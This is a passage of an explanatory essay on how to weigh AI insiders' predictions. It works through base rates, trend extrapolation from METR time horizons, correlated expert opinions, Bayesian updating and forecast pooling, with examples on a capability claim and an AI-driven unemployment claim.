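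The firm did best on what AI companies would do and how people would use their products, scoring 75% with half credit included. It scored 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% on investment, its own business, though it had graded only four investment predictions. It attributes its misses mainly to timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this happened only by 2022.

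The investors who made these predictions also graded them, so the scores may be generous. They marked as correct a prediction that dedicated AI alignment organisations would receive more than $100 million within a year. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) justifies that grade with the $450 million that Anthropic raised in May 2023, but Anthropic sells AI models, and only part of the money went to safety research. The investors publish a reason for every grade, so readers can regrade the predictions themselves.

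A success rate near 50% is respectable for predictions of specific events that usually don't happen in a given year. But the firm gives no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether it expected to be right half the time or nearly always.

### Three base rates for one claim

A forecaster who uses a base rate must first choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. This choice can change the rate a lot. For its questions about nuclear weapons, Tetlock's team listed 21 candidate countries in 1988, and three of them (India, Pakistan and North Korea) openly became nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. Counting all of the world's roughly 200 countries would have given 1.5%.

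OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has the same problem. It belongs with predictions about human-level AI, which go back to the field's founding workshop in 1956, but it is also a technology company's launch date. Because it depends on what AI can do, it also belongs with recent forecasts of benchmark scores.

The table below estimates each base rate with Laplace's rule, (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* cases. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a short run of failures doesn't produce an estimate of zero.

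| Reference class | Successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of human-level AI that had expired by 2012 | 0 of 15 | 1 ÷ 17 = 6% |
| Launch dates for self-driving cars on Brooks's slide from 2017 | 0 of 18 | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% |
| Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxi targets since 2024 | 3 of 5 | 4 ÷ 7 = 57% |
| Benchmark scores forecast for 2022 and 2025 | 7 of 9 | 8 ÷ 11 = 73% |

The benchmark row combines the first year of Jacob Steinhardt's contest with AI Digest's survey for 2025, and counts a success if AI scored at least as high as forecasters expected. The five robotaxi targets are the best-known ones, so 57% is only an illustration. But the two rows about launch dates show that the choice of predictions matters even within one kind of prediction. Most companies on Brooks's slide had no working driverless service when they named a date, while Waymo was expanding an existing one.

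People can get a lower rate by starting the count in 1956 or a higher one by starting in 2020. A narrow class of forecasts usually resembles the claim more closely, but it has fewer cases, so a few lucky results can change its rate considerably.

Splitting OpenAI's claim into two parts makes the choice of comparison less arbitrary. Completing long, well-defined research tasks resembles what benchmarks measure, so the high rate is a reasonable starting point for that part. Forecasts of launch dates for untried products are a closer comparison for choosing worthwhile research questions, because no long-running benchmark measures this and no company has released a system that does it reliably. Since the target requires both abilities, 73% is too high for the whole claim.

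### When extending a trend works

Extending a measured trend has often beaten expert judgement. In Mullins's study, 48% of forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those compiled from experts' opinions. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, so the gap may partly reflect that study's weaknesses. Tetlock's results also favour extending trends, as does the Persuasion Tournament, where individual forecasters did worse than an algorithm that continued the current trend.

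Fye and colleagues found that numerical methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Brin's forecast of self-driving cars fits this pattern.

Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the process behind the trend changes. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler pointed out that the top speed of travel had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, and invited readers to imagine the next step. Airline passengers today fly no faster than they did then. Around 2000, Kurzweil expected computer performance to keep accelerating, although chip engineers already knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. According to Luu, even undergraduate courses covered the problem.

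Forecasts can also go wrong because they start from bad measurements. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, it was actually rising by 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign that the increase was speeding up.

A trend is therefore a good guide if people have measured it consistently for years, its causes can continue, and the forecast doesn't reach too far ahead. METR's time horizons meet these conditions fairly well for the next year or so. Sarma and colleagues note that growth in computing power, one of the main causes of AI progress, follows from hardware economics and so has some predictive value.

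If an automated researcher must complete half of all research projects that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours, the 50% horizon would have to double about 2.6 times from its November 2026 level of 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, that would take nine and a half months, until about September 2027. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, it would take until about June 2028, just after OpenAI's deadline.

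Small differences in the growth rate matter much more over longer periods. The faster trend gives a horizon about 4.5 times as long as the slower one after 16 months, and about 270 times as long after five years. The trend can help assess predictions with a 2028 deadline, but is of very little use for 2032.

The trend also measures only the length of tasks that somebody else has defined. Anyone who extends it to a machine that chooses its own research questions must assume that the ability to choose questions improves along with the ability to complete longer tasks, and the trend contains no evidence for that.

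### How much past false alarms count

The 15 failed predictions of human-level AI were all wrong because it had not arrived by 2012, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence against the next prediction than to 15. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, every prediction of an earlier date will have failed, so the number of failures depends mostly on how many people made early predictions.

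The length of the wait for human-level AI is better evidence. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for cases where nothing else is known: if something has lasted *T* years, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*). Human-level AI has not arrived in the 70 years since 1956, so the rule gives about a 2% chance that it will arrive by March 2028.

That rule assumes that future attempts will be much like past ones. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem when nobody could predict when it would be solved, and said its age suggested that this would not happen soon. It was then 153 years old, so Gott's rule gave it an 8% chance of being solved within 14 years (14 ÷ 167). AI proved it in November 2026, almost exactly 14 years later. One success doesn't refute an 8% forecast, and their other example, the P versus NP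 problem, was still open. But the age of the Riemann hypothesis reflected how hard it was for human mathematicians, and became much less informative once machines could work on it too.

Past failures to build human-level AI are likewise somewhat weaker evidence against current predictions than they seem. When most of the 15 failed predictions were made, before the slump in AI funding and interest in the 1980s and 1990s, researchers were using different methods on far slower computers. Enthusiasts in every period have said that their technology was different, so anyone saying so now needs evidence that earlier enthusiasts lacked. By September 2026, OpenAI's models were completing more than a third of day-long research tasks without help, whereas no system of the 1970s could do a comparable part of a researcher's job.

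But new technology doesn't change the habits of the people making predictions. Kurzweil has pushed back his date for unlimited life expectancy by more than a year for every year that passes, much as Elon Musk has kept moving his date for AGI. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident even though computing, the field they predicted best, was about to transform the economy. A forecaster who discounts the old failures because AI has improved should still expect insiders to be too sure of their dates.

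## How much weight insider agreement deserves

Forecasters can use a base rate as a starting probability and adjust it when insiders agree. The size of the adjustment depends on how informative each insider's opinion is and how many of those opinions are independent. Forecasters can put numbers on both, though some of the numbers have to be guesses.

### Counting separate opinions

Averaging many forecasts works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Less cancels if everyone tends to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose *n* people are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

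*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

people whose errors are unrelated. The formula comes from comparing variances. If each person's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* correlated forecasts has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* unrelated ones has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives *m*.

| People who agree | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
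| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If the errors of a group's members have a correlation of *r*, the group never counts as more than 1/*r* independent people, however large it is. If *r* is 0.5, the limit is two people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper limits "remarkably low".

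Nobody has measured *r* for AI insiders. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models why experts in general agree and finds that the main reason is overlap in the information they use. Insiders share benchmarks, rumours and colleagues, so their *r* is unlikely to be small.

Broomell and Budescu also list correlations from earlier studies. When 13 managers and sales staff at Time magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The figures were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economics. These numbers can't be used directly in the formula because they are correlations between forecasts, not errors, and two forecasters who were always right would agree perfectly without sharing any errors.

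By the same formula, adding an outsider can help more than adding another insider. Five insiders with an *r* of 0.5 count as 1.67 independent people, and a sixth raises that only to 1.71. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.67.

### Updating a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard way to change a probability in response to evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The rule is

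new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how likely insiders are to make a claim if it will come true, divided by how likely they are to make it if it won't. A ratio of 3 triples the odds that the claim will come true. If the probability was 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability rises to 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75).

When five insiders make the same claim, multiplying by 3 five times is correct only if their evidence is entirely separate. In that case, the ratio is 243 and the probability is 98%. Otherwise, a better estimate is 3 raised to the power of the number of separate opinions.

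| Who makes the claim | Separate opinions | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 1 | 3 | 43% |
| Five, *r* = 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 48% |
| Five, *r* = 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 61% |
| Five, *r* = 0.1 | 3.6 | 51 | 93% |
| Five, *r* = 0 | 5 | 243 | 98% |

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives this adjustment for experts who are equally accurate and whose errors follow a bell curve. In one example, the starting probability is 50% and two slightly overconfident experts say 70% and 80%. The correct combined probability is 76% if their errors are almost perfectly correlated and 88% if their errors are unrelated. The second figure is higher than either expert's because each has evidence that the other lacks.

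Kahn also simulated groups of up to ten experts. Treating the experts as independent worked well when they were, but the accuracy of this approach fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. A plain average did about as well as his full model once the correlation reached 0.5.

### Estimating the likelihood ratio from a track record

A list of insiders' successes and failures isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose someone wrote down 200 possible AI events at the start of a year, then checked which ones insiders had predicted and which ones happened:

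| | Happened | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders predicted it | 30 | 40 |
| Insiders did not predict it | 10 | 120 |

Insiders predicted 30 of the 40 events that happened (75%) and 40 of the 160 that didn't (25%), so the likelihood ratio is 75 ÷ 25 = 3. Their silence is also informative, because only 10 of the 130 events they didn't predict happened (8%), compared with 20% of all events on the list.

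Most reviews of predictions include only the top row, where 30 of 70 predictions came true. Suppose that 56 of the 130 unpredicted events had happened instead of 10. The top row would be the same, but events would have been about as likely to happen whether or not insiders predicted them. The likelihood ratio would be about 1, so the predictions would be worthless as evidence.

The investors behind the State of AI Report have published outcomes only for the events they predicted, with 33 full successes in 69 predictions. Estimating a likelihood ratio from that requires a guess at how often such events happen anyway. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the answer is yes for about 30% of the yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. If the same rate applies here, the investors' 48% success rate implies a ratio of about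 2.1, or 3.1 with half credit for partly correct predictions. But Metaculus covers many subjects besides AI, and if half of the predicted events would have happened anyway, the ratio without half credit is below 1.

Motives affect the ratio too. If a chief executive would say that AGI is near whether or not it was, the statement provides no evidence. An employee's warning that could hurt the company should get a higher ratio, because fewer people would give one without a reason.

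### Stretching the date

Readers can also adjust an insider's forecast by accepting the event but moving the date. They can divide the forecast time by the insider's past pace ratio, so a two-year promise from someone with a ratio of 0.5 becomes four years.

Governments already make a similar adjustment for construction and equipment projects. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* tells British officials to lengthen the planned duration of equipment and development projects by 10% to 54% when they lack better evidence. That equals a pace ratio between 0.91 and 0.65. For standard buildings the adjustment is only 1% to 4%, since builders have put up many like them.

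The AI Futures Project applies the method to its own scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would take 28 months, until about August 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until about March 2028. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives nearly the same dates.

That update put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%, up from 65% in the first grading. Some of the increase may come from the forecasters dropping their mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had included one of their slowest results. A difference of a few months in the corrected date therefore means little.

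Stretching dates also assumes that the event will eventually happen. The AI Futures Project recommends stretching them only if events are roughly following the predicted path. Ford and GM abandoned their driverless taxis, so no pace ratio would have given the right date. Doubling the time allowed for the 11 missed self-driving claims would have made only Sergey Brin's correct, with one other still undecided.

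The pace can also change. Later stages could go faster than the early ones suggest if AI speeds up its own development, or slower if there is a shortage of computing power or a deliberate pause. A ratio from one kind of claim may not apply to another. For example, knowing that benchmark scores improved at 80% of a predicted pace doesn't help much in estimating how quickly companies will replace accountants.

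Finally, a predicted date that has been moved later still needs a separate estimate of its uncertainty, and models often leave out the risk that they are wrong. Eli Lifland's earlier model predicted an AI that could outperform the best programmers in December 2028. He used 2030 instead to allow for unknown mistakes, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His colleague Brendan Halstead similarly cut a newer model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%.

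### Combining several forecasts

Forecasters who state probabilities give more information than those who only agree or disagree, but someone still has to combine their numbers. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%, and the person who said 90% is an insider.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 30% |
| Average with double weight on the insider | 40% |
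| Median | 20% |
| Pooled odds | 23% |

Pooling the odds means multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability. This gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%, and a single forecast of exactly 0% would make the result zero. The median is the safest choice when one person may have misunderstood the question or exaggerated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

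Averaging several people's forecasts never gives a larger error than their average individual error, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). The averaged forecast is much more accurate only when the individual forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. If an event takes five years, forecasts of three and seven years average out exactly right. Forecasts of two and three years average 2.5, which is off by 2.5 years, the same as the average error of the two forecasts. Averaging insiders' predicted dates therefore doesn't correct them if they are all too early.

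Weighting people by their past accuracy often makes forecasts worse. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, found that a simple average often beats more sophisticated weights. One reason is that weights based on a short record are unreliable. Most AI insiders have made only a few predictions that can be scored, so one lucky prediction could double someone's weight.

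Researchers have also found that averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious when the forecasters have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown. Two people each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. That is the right combined answer if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, Laplace's rule gives three-quarters.

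The usual remedy is to push the combined forecast further from the starting probability, which researchers call extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) adds that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing, while those from people with very different sources need a lot. Insiders who share an office and read the same results are more like close collaborators. They also tend to be overconfident, whereas the theory behind extremizing assumes that each forecaster is well calibrated.

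No method settles whom to trust about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-run risk, so giving the accurate ones more weight would hardly have changed the group's view of those risks. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers, who know the subject, or superforecasters, who know how to forecast, deserve more weight on AGI.

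A better test will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions expire. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A capability claim due in one year

Suppose five insiders predict that a public model will have a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours, or one working month, by 20 November 2027. METR's trend would reach that length around September 2027 at the recent pace, but not until around June 2028 at the older, slower pace.

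Since the deadline falls between those two dates, 50% is a reasonable starting probability. It allows for a slowdown, and for the chance that METR can't find enough month-long tasks to measure a horizon that long. Also assume that each insider's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2, close to the lower estimate from the State of AI Report, and that *r* is 0.5.

1. Five insiders count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67 separate opinions.
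2. Their combined ratio is 2 to the power of 1.67, or about 3.2.
3. Odds of 1 become 3.2, which is a probability of 76%.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| *r* is 0.8 | 70% |
| *r* is 0 | 97% |
| Starting probability is 30% | 58% |
| Likelihood ratio is 1.2 | 58% |

The last row matters because the starting probability already uses METR's trend. If the insiders are mostly extending the same trend, treating their agreement as new evidence would count that trend twice, and only what they know from unreleased models should move the estimate. Probably only some of their evidence is private, so about 65% is easier to defend than 76%.

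Adjusting the predicted date for the pace of progress gives a compatible answer. Recent forecasts of AI's measured abilities have often been close to the right pace or too cautious. If progress runs at 0.8 to 1.2 times the predicted pace, an advance forecast to take one year would take 10 to 15 months, a range that includes the deadline.

### An employment claim due in three years

Now suppose five insiders say that US unemployment will reach 10% in at least one month before the end of 2029. It has reached 10% in three periods since 1948: 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. That is about one in every nine three-year periods, so assume a starting probability of 10%.

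Insiders deserve a lower likelihood ratio here. Their best-known job predictions to have come due were wrong, and they have no private data on how employers across the economy will respond to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also suggests that forecasters have less good data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. I assume a ratio of 1.5 for each insider, and an *r* of 0.7 because they rely on much the same argument.

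1. Five insiders count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 1.3 separate opinions.
2. Their combined ratio is 1.5 to the power of 1.3, or about 1.7.
3. Odds of 0.11 become 0.19, which is a probability of 16%.

Treating the five insiders as independent would have given a probability of 46%. Other insiders, such as Jensen Huang, reject the forecast, and leaving them out would make agreement look stronger than it is. Counting the dissenters as one opinion with a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.5 brings the probability back to 11%.

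Breaking the claim into steps helps check it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI becomes capable enough in time, a 25% chance that companies then adopt it fast enough, and a 40% chance that new work fails to make up for the lost jobs. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance that AI causes 10% unemployment. Adding the 10% chance of reaching that level for other reasons gives a total of about 15%. The three percentages are guesses, but they show why confidence about capability doesn't justify equal confidence about jobs.

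Date stretching is a poor way to adjust this claim. A pace ratio of 0.65 would move the deadline to mid-2031, but that ratio comes from a different kind of forecast, and AI may never push unemployment to 10%.

### Does inside information make base rates obsolete?

Insiders who have seen unreleased models might object that past failed forecasts are irrelevant to their own claims, and sometimes they are right. One participant in Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest already knew GPT-4's score, and no base rate could have improved on that. When an insider describes what an existing system has done, the claim is closer to testimony than to a forecast, and it can be very strong evidence.

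Even with inside information, a forecast needs a starting probability. If that is 6%, the base rate for old predictions of human-level AI, raising it to 50% takes evidence that is about 16 times as likely to appear if AGI is near as if it is not. Raising it to 90% takes evidence that is about 140 times as likely. Anyone who says that private evidence settles the matter is claiming evidence that strong, and should be able to describe something insiders would rarely see if AGI were not near.

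Insiders also had private information when they made their earlier predictions. Dario Amodei had seen Anthropic's programming tool in use before he predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and Elon Musk had Tesla's driving data. Their track record therefore already reflects the advantage of inside knowledge. That advantage may be larger now that companies hold models far better than their public ones. This is a reason to raise the likelihood ratio for claims about capability, but a much weaker reason to raise it for claims about employment.

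No track record can settle how much weight insiders' agreement about AGI deserves. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can test a forecaster's accuracy on an event that has never happened, and that people who are well calibrated on next year's benchmarks may be badly calibrated on AGI.

### Preparing for unlikely outcomes

Another objection is that the exact probability hardly matters when the possible losses are so large. Sarma and colleagues note that governments plan for a conflict over Taiwan or a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 even if they think either is unlikely, and recommend planning for AGI in the same way.

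That is a good argument for preparing, but not for believing the event is likely. In the simplest case, a precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the event is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If mass unemployment would cause $50 billion of avoidable harm, a $1 billion programme that prevented all of it would be worthwhile at any probability above 2%. A $20 billion programme with the same effect would be worthwhile only above 40%.

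At the 11% to 16% from the employment example, only the cheaper programme is worthwhile. At the mistaken figure of 46%, which treated five insiders as independent, both would have seemed worthwhile. Careful estimates therefore matter most for precautions that are expensive or that do harm if the forecast is wrong, such as telling students to avoid a profession where they will be needed.

Governments can also delay some expensive decisions until they have better evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They think governments can help workers as job losses appear, but should base security measures on what AI systems are able to do.
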